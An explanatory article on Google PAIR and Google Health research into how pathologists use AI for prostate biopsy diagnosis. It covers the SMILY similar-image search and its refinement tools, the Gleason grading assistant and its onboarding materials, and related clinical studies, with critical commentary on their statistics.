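# Google PAIR's research on how doctors work with AI in medical decisions

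## The team, the diagnosis and the first image search

People + AI Research (PAIR) is a research group at Google that studies how people use AI systems and builds tools to help them do so. Between 2019 and 2021, its members worked with Google Health, the company's medical research group, on AI for pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease by examining tissue. The work involved two systems and mostly concerned prostate biopsies. SMILY ("Similar Medical Images Like Yours") searches a database for tissue images that resemble one the pathologist has selected. The grading assistant marks cancer on a biopsy and grades how aggressive it looks. Both systems were useful but made mistakes, and the researchers wanted to know how a doctor can work well with such a system.

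### PAIR and Google Health

Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, scientists at Google Brain, then one of the company's main AI research groups, announced PAIR on 10 July 2017. In their launch post (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2017, in *PAIR*), they argued that AI would be more useful if its builders had people in mind from the start. They divided PAIR's research by audience: engineers who build AI, professionals who use it in their work, and everyday users. Doctors came first in their list of professionals.

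PAIR has moved within Google several times. Stanford HAI's *Fernanda Viégas* profile describes it as part of Google Brain. By May 2023 it belonged to a responsible-AI team within Google Research, according to its co-leads, Dixon and Terry (2023), in *Responsible AI at Google Research*. In April 2024 Google's chief executive, Pichai, moved Google Research's responsible-AI teams to Google DeepMind. His note to staff, *Building for our AI future*, does not name PAIR, but later pages place the group at DeepMind. *How Google DeepMind is advancing multi-party AI research with Deliberate Lab* (Bhatia, 2026), an interview by the recruitment company Prolific, refers to "Google DeepMind PAIR", and the personal page of Carrie Cai, first author of the main SMILY user study, lists her as a DeepMind scientist and a manager in PAIR.

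Google PAIR still exists in 2026, and its website still offers its design guide and open-source tools. Much of its recent research concerns language models. For instance, *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform for live experiments on groups of people and language models. In its first 12 months of public access, 9,195 participants used the platform.

Attributing the pathology papers to PAIR takes some care, because their authors did not give it as their affiliation. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) lists Google Brain and Google Health. At least five of its eleven authors have a documented tie to PAIR: Cai, Emily Reif, Michael Terry (a co-lead by 2023) and PAIR's two founders. Google Research's *Emily Reif* page describes her as a PAIR engineer and includes SMILY among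 her projects.

*Similar image search for histopathology* (Hegde, Hipp and colleagues, 2019), the paper on the underlying search engine, lists Google AI Healthcare as the Google affiliation, although Cai, Reif and Terry are also among its authors. In a company blog post on both papers, *Building SMILY, a Human-Centric, Similar-Image Search Tool for Pathology*, Hegde and Cai (2019) thank members of Google Health and PAIR together. Google Health probably built the engine with help from PAIR, and PAIR's share was probably largest in the work on how doctors use it.

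### How a pathologist grades a prostate biopsy

In a prostate biopsy, a doctor takes thin cores of tissue with a needle. The laboratory slices and stains them, and a pathologist looks for cancer under a microscope or on a scanned image. If there is cancer, the pathologist grades it by the shape of its glands. In Gleason pattern 3, the glands are still separate. In pattern 4, many are fused or poorly formed, and in pattern 5, little gland structure remains. The report gives two patterns, usually with the more common one first, so 3+4 means mostly pattern 3 with some pattern 4. A second scale sorts these scores into five grade groups, where 3+3 is grade group 1 and 3+4 is grade group 2.

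Cai and colleagues met with three pathologists for an hour about every other week over several months to learn how they reach a diagnosis. The pathologists start with a hypothesis, such as Gleason 3, and alternatives to rule out, such as Gleason 4, then weigh the evidence for each. If they are still unsure, they look for similar cases in textbooks or online, ask an expert for a second opinion, or order more tests.

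When searching for similar cases, these pathologists wanted images that looked as much as possible like their own case but came from different diagnostic categories, so that they would not miss a diagnosis. One of them called this a "safety net" and phrased the question as "what else could this look like?"

Graders disagree because cancers of different grades can look alike. The extent of gland fusion is a key factor in separating grade 3 from grade 4. Pathologists told Cai and colleagues that the distinction between two diagnoses is often continuous, so each grader has to decide where the next grade begins.

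A 2020 study of the grading assistant, whose abstract appears on Google Research's *Carrie Jun Cai* page, gives some idea of the size of the problem. Twenty general pathologists graded 240 biopsies, and without AI their grade matched the majority opinion of specialists in urological pathology in 69.7% of reviews. This figure is not the rate at which two general pathologists agree with each other.

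In that study, researchers used the specialists' majority opinion as the ground truth, the expert labels against which a model or a doctor is judged. For a Gleason grade, the ground truth is a judgement about how tissue looks, so a "wrong" grade on a borderline case may be a mistake or a defensible reading that most of the panel did not share.

The disagreement matters because doctors typically use the grade to decide what to do next. Cai and colleagues mention chemotherapy, surgery and watchful waiting as options. The border between patterns 3 and 4 is especially important, since doctors commonly monitor a cancer that shows only pattern 3 and are more willing to treat it once pattern 4 appears. A man may have an unnecessary operation if the grade is too high, or wait too long for treatment if it is too low.

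### How the search engine works

Finding a similar case by hand is slow, partly because the images are so large. A scanned slide can measure 100,000 pixels on each side. Hegde and colleagues point out that a tumour 100 pixels across would fill one-millionth of that area. Hospitals usually record a diagnosis for the whole slide or case, so a doctor who runs a text search for "carcinoma" may find the right slide but still have to look for the right spot on it.

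SMILY searches by image, using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for an image, and similar images get similar lists. The numbers can be treated as coordinates. Two numbers would place each image on a flat map, with similar images close together. SMILY uses 128 numbers, so its map has 128 dimensions.

The network got this ability from everyday photographs. Hegde and colleagues used a model that had trained on about 500 million pictures of things such as dogs, trees and manufactured objects, in 18,000 classes, with no tissue images among them. (The blog post by Hegde and Cai gives 5 billion; the paper is the more detailed account.) Training used images in sets of three: a reference image *I*, say of a dog; another picture from its class, *I⁺*, such as a second dog; and a picture from some other class, *I⁻*, such as a tree. If *f* stands for the network's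 embedding, training adjusted the network to make

‖*f*(*I*) − *f*(*I⁺*)‖ < ‖*f*(*I*) − *f*(*I⁻*)‖

so that the two images of the same class end up closer together than the two of different classes. After enough examples the network computes useful distances for images of kinds it has never processed, and the engineers' bet was that this would extend to tissue.

To build the database, SMILY cuts slides into patches of 300 by 300 pixels and computes an embedding for each. Tissue has no right way up, so it stores eight embeddings per patch, one for every combination of quarter turn and mirror image. When a pathologist draws a box around a region, SMILY computes the embedding *q* of that region and measures its distance to each stored embedding *x*:

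*d*(*q*, *x*) = √[(*q*₁ − *x*₁)² + … + (*q*₁₂₈ − *x*₁₂₈)²]

The search results are the patches with the smallest distances, called the nearest neighbours. SMILY keeps only the best orientation of each patch and drops results within 1,000 pixels of one another, because otherwise a page of results might show the same gland several times.

The method is practical for large databases. Hegde and colleagues built one with about a billion patches from prostate, breast, lung and colon slides, and the median search took 1.3 seconds using 400 computers.

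They also plotted the embeddings. The network, which had no training in anatomy, had grouped tissue more by its visible structure than by the organ it came from. Patches from one organ were scattered across different clusters, while patches with the same tissue feature, such as arteries or fat, separated more clearly.

### The 2019 accuracy tests

Hegde and colleagues tested the engine in two ways, both with slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive of tumour data. For the first test, three pathologists outlined features on the slides, including arteries, nerves, fat and smooth muscle. The prostate database held 45,000 patches from 15 slides, divided equally among nine features, and the researchers ran 9,000 queries from five other slides. They counted a search as successful if at least one of the top five results had the same label as the query.

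SMILY succeeded in 62.0% of prostate searches. An older method called SIFT, which describes an image by hand-designed visual features, succeeded in 44.2%, and random selection in 28.3%. When SMILY was wrong, it often returned a closely related feature, such as a vein instead of an artery. In a similar test on Gleason patterns, it scored 73.1% and SIFT scored 62.1%. When the researchers mixed breast, colon and prostate tissue, SMILY found the right feature 65.3% of the time, but the right feature from the right organ only 40.0% of the time.

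Incomplete labels make these scores hard to interpret. The pathologists did not mark everything on a slide, and each patch counted under one label even when it contained several features. In an example from Hegde and colleagues, the query shows fat and SMILY returns a patch with both fat and an artery. If the pathologist labelled that patch "artery", this good result counts as an error. The outlines were also loose, because the researchers asked only that about 70% of a marked area be the named feature. Some patches may therefore have carried the label of a feature they barely contained, so a poor result could count as a success.

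The random baseline is also puzzling. If five patches are drawn independently from a database with nine equally common features, the chance of at least one match is 1 − (8/9)⁵, or about 45%. This is well above the reported 28.3% and almost the same as SIFT's score. Hegde and colleagues do not describe in their methods how they drew the random results for this test, so SMILY's lead over SIFT is easier to interpret than its lead over chance.

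In the second test, pathologists judged the results themselves, which dealt with the labelling problem. For each query, they saw four images, either all from SMILY or all random, without knowing which. An image scored 100% if it shared a tissue feature with the query and 0% if not. For prostate tissue, SMILY's results averaged 62.1% and the random images 26.8%.

The scores of 62.0% and 62.1% are close by coincidence, because the two tests measured different things. The first required one good result in five, while the second averaged over every result, which is a harder standard. The blinded test is the better evidence that SMILY finds related tissue.

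The evidence that SMILY finds the right grade is weaker. For cancer queries, the pathologists gave a result 50 points if it contained tumour of a different grade from the query, and 75 if the grade matched too. SMILY averaged 61.0 and random results 30.0, so many of SMILY's results could have had the wrong grade, which is what a pathologist with a borderline biopsy needs to settle. The prostate queries also came from only five slides, so thousands of patches represented very few patients. Hegde and colleagues wanted more slides to cover the variety of laboratory processing. Nobody used SMILY to make a diagnosis in either test.

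These scores, including SMILY's 62%, date from 2019 and don't show how well tissue-image search performs in 2026. Hegde and colleagues expected that training on tissue images could improve the embeddings, and research groups have since trained large networks directly on pathology slides and used their embeddings for search.

### Why better accuracy is not enough

SMILY turns a patch into a single embedding, which produces a single ranking. Suppose a patch contains both inflammation and fused glands. A pathologist studying the inflammation and another deciding between grades 3 and 4 would submit the same patch and get the same results, though they need different ones. A stronger network would fix some of SMILY's errors, but it would still give both pathologists the same ranking.

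The same doctor can also want different things within a few minutes. One pathologist told Cai and colleagues that inflammation might be interesting at one moment and a distraction at the next, when "everything around it" mattered instead.

One way to settle the question in advance is to train a separate model for each task. Hegde and colleagues accept that a model built only to count dividing cells, for example, may do so more accurately than SMILY. But they object that every new task would need its own labelled data, software and place in the laboratory's workflow.

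Defining "similar" as "of the same grade" would also cause a problem for grading, even if an engineer trained the network to match grades perfectly. A pathologist who correctly suspected Gleason 3 would see only Gleason 3 images. They could not compare the sample with look-alikes from other grades, as they wanted to do to guard against a mistake.

Hegde and colleagues concluded that a search engine should return a broad variety of results when it has no information about the doctor's purpose. The alternative is to let the doctor supply that information. SMILY's refinement tools were designed for this, and they let the doctor specify which kind of similarity matters.

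The studies that followed from this work fall into two groups, according to the system that the pathologists used.

The search tool, which finds similar images and leaves the grade to the doctor:

- May 2019: Cai and colleagues presented SMILY with refinement tools at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, after a study with 12 pathologists.

The grading assistant, which gives a verdict of its own:

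- 2019: "Hello AI", an interview study with 21 pathologists, asked what doctors want to know about an AI assistant before they use it.
- 2020: The grading study in *JAMA Network Open* compared the grades of 20 pathologists with and without the assistant.
- 2021: A case study described how the team developed onboarding materials, which introduce the assistant to new users.

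## Giving pathologists control over an imperfect search

Cai and colleagues designed the refinement tools over months of sessions with three pathologists. They began with interviews and paper cut-outs of search results, asking the pathologists to think aloud, and later used working prototypes. The pathologists wanted to tell the search which part of an image mattered, and one wanted to single out a gland and say "that's the thing!"

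Pathologists can single out a feature, such as a gland, only if it has a location in the image. They also cared about patterns that run through a whole image, which they described with words such as "sheets", "rosette" and "silky". Sometimes it helps to search for a feature that the patient's image lacks, for example to find out how more gland fusion would affect the diagnosis. Cai and colleagues built three refinement tools to cover these situations. The tools change only the query, which is the point on SMILY's map from which it measures distances, without changing the neural network.

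### The three refinement tools

The region tool lets the pathologist crop the image to the feature of interest and use the crop as the new query. This is useful when something large but irrelevant dominates the image. SMILY compares the crop only with database images of a similar size, so the database holds smaller crops as well as full patches. The network also needs images of certain proportions, so if the pathologist draws a long, thin box, SMILY outlines in red the area it will actually use.

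With the example tool, the pathologist pins search results that show the right feature, and SMILY searches for similar images. This suits a pattern that is easy to recognise but hard to crop. SMILY averages the embeddings of the pinned images and searches from that average, no longer using the embedding of the patient's own image. Cai and colleagues chose this design because early users found the results easier to interpret when they stayed close to the pinned examples. But it also means that the patient's tissue affects the results only through the pathologist's choice of examples.

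The third tool is a set of concept sliders, which let pathologists request more or less of a named feature, such as fused glands. A slider helps when no result shows the feature, or when every result that shows it also contains something distracting.

The version of SMILY with refinement tools also let pathologists limit the results to the diagnoses they wanted to compare, or split one diagnosis into visual subgroups. A scatterplot, coloured by diagnosis, showed how far each result was from the query.

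### How a concept slider works

The sliders work because a direction on the embedding map can correspond to a human concept, even if nobody taught the network that concept. In word embeddings, for example, the step from "queen" to "king" is about the same as the step from "woman" to "man". A direction that corresponds to a concept is called a concept activation vector (CAV).

To find CAVs for tissue, Cai and colleagues asked pathologists to list the concepts that matter in diagnosing prostate cancer. Two pathologists then marked which of these appeared in each of 100 images. For each concept, a linear classifier looks for a flat boundary that separates the embeddings of images with the concept from a random sample of those without it. On a two-dimensional map, this boundary would be a straight line. The CAV, *V*, is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the side with the concept.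 If *q* is the embedding of the query and *s* is the slider setting, the new query is

*q′* = *q* + *sV*

and a negative setting moves the query the other way.

As an invented example, suppose that each embedding had only two numbers. The query is *q* = (1, 2), the CAV for fused glands is *V* = (0.8, 0.6), and the pathologist sets the slider to 0.5. Then

*q′* = (1, 2) + 0.5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.4, 2.3)

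Suppose the database contains one image at (1.1, 2.0) and another at (1.5, 2.4). The first is 0.10 from the original query and the second is 0.64, so the first ranks higher. The patient's tissue hasn't changed, but the distances from the new query are 0.42 and 0.14, so the second image now ranks first. It lies further in the "fused" direction, so it probably shows more gland fusion.

Each new slider needs labelled images, and pathologists' time is expensive, so Cai and colleagues tested how many labels they needed. For the same concept, CAVs trained on 20 labels and CAVs trained on all the labels had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, which means the angle between them was about 26 degrees. That is close, since two random directions in 128 dimensions are usually almost perpendicular. Twenty labels therefore give nearly the same slider as the full set, though the full set may itself capture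 the concept badly.

### Blind ratings and failures

Before testing the whole system, the researchers checked whether each tool changed the results as intended. Two pathologists used a 7-point scale to rate how strongly a concept appeared in the search results, without knowing which results came from a refined search. The region test used ten images in which the important gland structure filled only about a quarter of the image. The tests of the other two tools used the same 40 images and four concepts: the amount of stroma (the supporting tissue around the glands), overstaining with the dye eosin, fused glands and tubular glands.

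| Refinement tool | Mean rating without the tool | Mean rating with the tool | Cases where the tool increased the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 2.8 | 5.3 | 88% |
| Example | 2.8 | 4.6 | 82% |
| Concept slider | 2.6 | 5.4 | 99% |

All three tools worked in this sense, but the ratings only measure whether a search for fused glands returns fused glands, not whether it leads to a better diagnosis. The region test used images chosen to suit the tool, so its score is not directly comparable with the other two.

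The example tool made the search results worse in 7% of cases. Sometimes the original results contained no good example to pin. In other cases the pinned images were "impure", meaning they showed the right concept along with several others, and the average carried all of those concepts into the next search.

The sliders had a different problem, because the direction a classifier finds may not match the concept a pathologist has in mind. Early users expected "less fused" to return separate glands, but sometimes it returned tissue with no glands at all. This makes sense given the training, since tissue without glands also has no fused glands. Cai and colleagues responded by training some CAVs against the opposite concept instead of a random sample.

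At its maximum setting, the fused-glands slider sometimes returned benign stroma, whose small dots look like extremely fused glands. This mistake is worrying in a cancer search, although the researchers describe it as rare. They suggest including look-alikes among the negative examples when training a CAV. In a separate check, another pathologist tried to name each slider's concept from its images alone. The pathologist identified most of them, but for fused glands also guessed three other concepts, two of which tend to occur with gland fusion.

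### The user study

Twelve pathologists, with an average of 9.8 years' experience after residency, then tried SMILY with refinement tools on prostate images. For comparison, they also used a conventional interface that only listed images by similarity. Each pathologist took a 30-minute tutorial, assessed six images over an hour and a half, and then filled out a questionnaire and was interviewed.

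Cai and colleagues chose images that pathologists had disagreed on. Two were on the border between cancer grades, two contained an irrelevant feature larger than the relevant one, and two contained a mixture of patterns. For each type, participants assessed one image with SMILY and the other with the conventional interface, in random order.

All twelve pathologists preferred SMILY overall, seven of them "totally". On 7-point scales, they rated the images it found as more useful for diagnosis (4.7 against 3.7) and reported less effort (2.8 against 3.3), though their frustration did not differ significantly. They also rated SMILY higher for helping them think through the diagnosis (5 against 3.4) and said they would be more likely to use it in practice (5.58 against 2.67).

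Pathologists went through an average of 2.6 further pages of results with the conventional interface, but only 0.4 with SMILY, where they usually stayed on the first page and refined the search. A typical step took 15 seconds with the sliders and 86 seconds with the example tool, probably because choosing examples takes time.

It is unclear which parts of SMILY led to the better results, because the conventional interface lacked the filters, subgroups and scatterplot as well as the refinement tools. The pathologists could also probably guess which interface was new, even though the researchers called them "Version A" and "Version B".

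The study found no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy between the two interfaces (*p* = 0.55), but it was too small to show that they were equally accurate. Twelve pathologists with six images each produced only 72 assessments, or 36 per interface. If they were right 60% of the time with both, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 23 percentage points in either direction. The study could easily have missed a 10-point drop or improvement. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that detecting subtle differences would take a full clinical trial. The study also used contested images, which makes accuracy harder to measure because any answer key reflects one side of an existing disagreement.

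The pathologists also trusted SMILY more than the conventional interface. The researchers measured trust with questionnaire statements about two qualities from a 1995 model of trust within organisations: capability (whether the system can do its job) and benevolence (roughly, whether it serves the user's interests). SMILY scored 6 for capability and 5.8 for benevolence, while the conventional interface scored 4.7 and 2.6. The much larger gap in benevolence suggests that the pathologists cared at least as much about being able to steer the search as about how well it performed.

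These scores do not show that the extra trust was justified. To find that out, researchers would have to check whether pathologists relied on search results when they were relevant and discounted them when they were misleading. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tested a different kind of AI and found that participants who scored higher on trust questionnaires were more likely to follow the AI's advice. If a control makes doctors trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, they may also accept more of its mistakes.

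### Telling the machine's errors from one's own

When SMILY returned something unexpected, the pathologists could not tell whether the search had gone wrong or they had missed something, so they also used the tools to find out which. One pathologist kept getting images of a condition called prostatic intraepithelial neoplasia (PIN) and said, "Now I'm questioning myself."

To find out what was misleading the search, pathologists removed the part of the image they suspected and searched again. One proposed cutting out a second gland to see whether it was causing the strange results. If the results disappear without the gland, it was probably responsible, and the pathologist can decide whether it matters for the diagnosis. If they remain, the cause is elsewhere in the image, possibly in something the pathologist overlooked. After a while, some participants cropped out troublesome areas before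 searching.

This is a reasonable test, but it only helps to explain why an image appeared. The pathologist must still judge whether the gland is medically important, and one who wrongly dismisses it will mistake a useful warning for a search error. Cropping also changes the size of the database images that SMILY compares, so the two searches differ in more than the missing gland.

Cai and colleagues present this kind of testing as a complement to AI-generated explanations. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises earlier research as finding that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to the AI's advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. The SMILY study did not measure whether hands-on testing does any better.

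The same freedom to experiment could lead a doctor to a false conclusion. Some pathologists used the search to judge how likely a diagnosis was, and felt more certain when refining the search brought up more images from the category they suspected. But the extra matches may reflect the pathologist's own choices. A pathologist who suspects Gleason 4 and moves the slider towards fused glands should expect more Gleason 4 images whatever the patient has. Pinning Gleason 4 examples has the same effect, since the patient's image then plays no part in the search.

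One participant noticed this and worried about "injecting too much of my interpretation" into the search. Cai and colleagues warn that refinement could encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or favour evidence for what one already believes, and that users may believe the results are improving when they are not. They found no evidence that SMILY made decisions worse, but, as explained above, the study was too small to rule this out. Researchers have since studied confirmation bias in experiments with AI advice.

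They suggest that the system could highlight refinements the user has not tried, or alert the user when a refinement increases the evidence for a diagnosis outside their current focus. Someone working towards Gleason 4 might then learn that the last change had brought up more images of Gleason 3. They tested neither idea. The existing filter might also help if a pathologist uses it to keep images of competing diagnoses on the screen.

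### Tests of image search in other fields

Other research groups have directly tested whether searching for similar images makes doctors more accurate. The largest test had discouraging results. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020), 302 participants from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists, diagnosed images of skin lesions. They chose among seven categories, first alone and then with one of several kinds of support.

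When the AI displayed a probability for each of the seven diagnoses, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. Image search based on the same neural network did not improve accuracy. Participants took an average of 16.5 seconds with it, compared with 4.6 seconds with the probabilities, and increasingly ignored it.

The search in that study always showed the four closest images from each category. This is similar to the look-alikes from different diagnoses that the pathologists in the SMILY sessions had asked for. But participants had to compare up to 28 small pictures, often on a phone, and had no way to specify which feature mattered. Tschandl and colleagues caution that their result applies to this form of image search, and they cite the SMILY study as a reason to think another form might help.

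Later results are more encouraging. *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* (Rumberger, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 radiologists on 48 MRI scans. Each radiologist read eight cases, four of them with an image search available. They could use Google and specialist reference sites for all eight, so the study compared the image search with ordinary practice. Accuracy was 63.19% without the image search and 73.61% with it, a difference that was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.049).

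The paper emphasises a larger gain, from 55.88% when radiologists used only their usual references to 70.59% when they used only the image search. But the radiologists chose which to use on each case, so the two sets of cases may have differed in difficulty. Comparing results by whether the search was available is more reliable. Accuracy was lower with the search for 5 of the 36 radiologists and on 9 of the 48 cases, and on three of those cases it fell from two-thirds to zero. Rumberger and colleagues did not test whether misleading search results caused these declines.

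Two studies of lung scans found inconclusive gains. Röhrich and colleagues, in *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system on the interpretation of chest CTs*, had eight radiologists read 108 scans. Accuracy was 42.2% with the search and 34.7% without (*p* = 0.083), while reading time fell by 31.3%. *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* (2025) reports accuracy of 53.6% with the search and 35.7% without, but with only three readers and 28 patients.

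The study closest to SMILY's setting is *Preclinical Evaluation of an Interactive Image Search System of Oral Pathology* (Herdiantoputri, Komura and colleagues, 2025). Twenty-eight pathologists diagnosed ten oral tumour cases with and without an interactive search of tissue images. With the search, accuracy rose by 12.05% for the first diagnosis they listed and by 21.61% when a correct diagnosis anywhere in their top three counted. Poor queries may have caused some of the remaining errors, so giving pathologists more control over a search also makes its results depend more on how well they use it.

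Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment*, tested a search tool on liver cancer grading. Four pathologists assessed 25 liver slides alone, then again at least a month later with the five most similar slides from the search. Their average accuracy rose from 51% to 81%. On another 25 slides, which they checked for the spread of breast cancer, it rose from 85% to 91%. The unaided session always came first, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the slides a second time.

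Every pathologist became more confident on both tasks, including one whose accuracy on the breast cancer slides fell from 92% to 88%. That drop amounts to a single slide and could easily be chance, but a doctor can feel more certain without being more accurate.

None of these studies compared a search with refinement tools to the same search without them, so they cannot settle whether the tools improve diagnosis. There is better evidence that control can improve the search results. In *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors*, Roesel, Kiermeyer and colleagues (2026) used networks trained on large collections of pathology slides, whereas SMILY's network was trained on everyday photographs. With the largest network, the top result had the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when a pathologist chose the region to search with, and 53.5% when software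 chose it. The software had little training data, so a better automatic method might close the gap. Roesel and colleagues have yet to test whether the tool improves pathologists' diagnoses.

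## Preparing pathologists to work with an AI assistant

Unlike SMILY, the grading assistant produces its own grade. When that grade differs from the pathologist's, the pathologist has to decide which one to believe. Google's researchers therefore studied onboarding, and started by asking doctors what they would want to know before using such a system.

### What pathologists asked about

In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions for prostate cancer. Before using the AI, the pathologists wanted to know how it behaves in general. This goes far beyond explaining a single prediction, for example by pointing to the glands that led the AI to choose Gleason pattern 4.

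Pathologists asked how accurate the AI assistant was, overall and on tissue that people find difficult. They asked what information it used, such as the patient's history, whose labels it had learned from, and whether it tended to grade severely or leniently. They also asked what its designers had optimised it for. A model built to work alone may suit a doctor less well than one built to make up for common human errors. A model that catches nearly every cancer will usually also raise more false alarms.

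The pathologists compared this to what they know about colleagues they ask for second opinions. Over time, they learn what standards a colleague applies and how these fit with their own habits. Suppose a colleague tends to grade severely. If she calls a borderline biopsy 3+4, that is weak evidence for the grade, because she often does so. If she calls it 3+3, that is much stronger evidence, because it goes against her tendency. Even a very good explanation of one verdict would not reveal her tendency, which shows only over many cases.

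Interviews like these can show what doctors want to know, but not whether knowing it improves their decisions. The researchers soon had a chance to learn more, because they needed onboarding materials for the 2020 grading study.

### How the questions changed the assistant

*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team wrote these materials. Many of the pathologists' questions had no ready answer, and looking for answers led the team to change the model and its data. Another team could follow the five parts of this work as a procedure.

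The team began by comparing the model's errors with pathologists' errors. Pathologists had asked about the model's strengths and weaknesses, but standard accuracy figures did not help them. To decide when to defer to the model on some type of case, a doctor needs to know both its accuracy and their own, and the pathologists did not know theirs. To measure the model's quality, the engineers had already started comparing it with general pathologists who worked without AI. The team now used this comparison to find where doctors had the most to gain, and one clear area was telling grade group 1 from grade group 2.

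Pathologists also wanted to know how the model handled difficult subtypes, such as crushed tissue or the cribriform pattern, in which a gland looks like a sieve. The team could not tell them, because its labels recorded only Gleason grades. Expert labelling is expensive, so the team put it off until the model stopped improving and the engineers suspected that targeting specific kinds of error would help. Experts then labelled artefacts, which are flaws in the tissue sample, and sub-patterns of Gleason 5. The new labels improved the model and let the team answer the pathologists' questions, though the team collected them mainly to improve the model and only partly for onboarding.

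These labels matter because an overall score can be misleading. A model may do well on cases that doctors also find easy but badly on the ones where they would want its help.

The team also had to collect the model's "non-human" errors, which no pathologist would make. The model had learned to associate visual patterns with labels without being taught any biology, so it could divide a single gland in two and mark one half as cancer and the other as healthy. A pathologist who sees such an error for the first time may lose confidence in the model even where it is reliable. Different engineers had worked on different parts of the model and no one had a complete list of these errors, so the team had to gather them person by person. The onboarding materials then explained that the AI matches visual patterns and gave one or two examples of the strange results.

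Even when engineers had the facts, they often expressed them in ways doctors could not use. The researchers wrote a list of questions for engineers and tried it out on another team. When they asked about the model's inputs, one engineer answered "images and metadata". They then reworded the question to ask what a doctor would normally consider that the model did not have. The engineer then said that the model had not been trained on how the disease progresses over time, which a doctor can act on.

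Finally, the team had to decide which errors were most serious. Pathologists objected far more strongly to missed cancer than to false alarms, because they could review a false alarm but might never look at a spot the model hadn't flagged. The team therefore tuned the model to miss less tumour. Some pathologists were also especially alarmed when the model wrongly reported Gleason pattern 5, the most severe. Others asked for help with tissue they found hard to classify, such as artefacts and precancerous growths, so the team added training data for these. Tuning a model to miss less cancer usually produces more false alarms, but Cai and colleagues give no before-and-after figures for judging the trade-off.

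The team learned much of this after it had partly built the model, so it had to relabel data, retrain and run new evaluations. Cai and colleagues recommend drafting onboarding materials much earlier, even before a model exists. Doctors could read a mock version that describes the model's planned strengths, and their reactions could guide what the engineers build. The materials then work as a "boundary object", the paper's term for something that people from different professions can all refer to while working on a shared project. The advice is sensible, but it is based on one team's account of its own work, without comparison to a team that did things differently.

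### The rule for grade groups 1 and 2

The pathologists read the finished slides before the grading study. The slides covered the interface, the training data, the qualifications of the experts who labelled it, and the assistant's strengths and weaknesses compared with those of general pathologists. The pathologists also received a short summary in each of the eight weeks they reviewed biopsies.

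The advice participants found most useful was to "carefully consider the AI's suggestion" if they were unsure between grade groups 1 and 2 and the assistant had chosen group 1, to avoid grading too high.

This advice came from a question pathologists had asked: if I think this case is grade group 2, how likely am I to be over-grading it? Ordinary accuracy figures do not give this likelihood, because they start from the true grade, which the doctor does not know. In an invented example, a pathologist grades 100 biopsies, of which 60 are really grade group 1 and 40 are really grade group 2. She grades 42 of the 60 correctly and calls the other 18 group 2. She also grades 36 of the 40 group 2 cases correctly. By the usual measure, she is right on 70% of group 1 cases. But 18 of the 54 biopsies she calls group 2 are really group 1, so when she calls a case group 2, she is over-grading it one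 time in three.

Now suppose the assistant looks at the same 54 biopsies. It chooses group 1 for 15 of the 18 she over-graded and, wrongly, for 6 of the 36 she got right. When she chooses group 2 and the assistant chooses group 1, the assistant is right in 15 of 21 cases, or 71%. When both choose group 2, they are right in 30 of 33, or 91%. She therefore has good reason to look again when the assistant chooses the lower group.

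It isn't a good reason to give in automatically, because she would then under-grade six patients. The advice also depends on the assistant and the pathologist making different mistakes. If the assistant over-graded the same biopsies she did, its grades would rarely differ from hers when she was wrong. Because specialists set the ground truth, the rule in effect encourages general pathologists to grade more like specialists.

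Several participants described using the onboarding information. One "remembered to really pay attention" when the assistant chose 3+3 and they were considering 3+4. Others said they took the assistant more seriously because the team had checked it against specialists, and one said they would have trusted it less without the onboarding.

As with SMILY, greater trust is not an advantage in itself. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier research, found that in 10 of 11 studies, clinicians' existing attitude towards AI affected how readily they accepted its recommendations. Besides improving this attitude, the rule for grade groups 1 and 2 identifies a situation in which the assistant's opinion is especially valuable.

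### Did remembering the rule help?

Seventeen of the 20 pathologists gave complete feedback after the study. Nine mentioned the rule and eight did not, despite the weekly summaries. One admitted they should probably have reread the material after using the tools for a few weeks. Cai and colleagues then compared how accurately the two groups had graded.

| Pathologists | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Gain |
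|---|---|---|---|
| Nine who mentioned the rule | 71% | 78% | 7 points |
| Eight who did not | 69% | 72% | 3 points |

The nine who mentioned the rule scored significantly higher than the other eight with AI (*p* = 0.003) but not without it (*p* = 0.48), which makes it less likely that the nine were simply better at grading.

These results fit the idea that the rule helped, but they do not show that onboarding caused the difference. All 17 pathologists received the same onboarding, so the analysis compares people who remembered it with people who did not mention it. Those who read the slides carefully may also have studied the assistant's output carefully, and might have gained more from it without any rule. Pathologists may also have remembered the rule because it had helped them several times, since the researchers asked about it after the grading was over.

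The researchers also thought of the comparison only after the study, and 17 people can be divided into groups in so many ways that some will show a difference by chance. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this post hoc analysis cannot establish causation. They report no test of the 4-point difference between the two gains, the figure most relevant to whether the rule helped.

A better test would give the rule to a random half of the pathologists. It would also analyze separately the biopsies where the pathologist leaned towards group 2 and the assistant chose group 1. If the rule works as intended, most of the extra gain should come from those cases.

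### Later experiments on teaching rules

Other researchers have run randomised tests of this kind, though not with doctors. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) recruited people online to judge whether blurred road photographs contained a traffic light. People scored 78.5% and the AI scored 79.0%. An algorithm used earlier participants' answers to search for kinds of image on which people should have relied on the AI either more or less than they did. A language model then described each kind in words.

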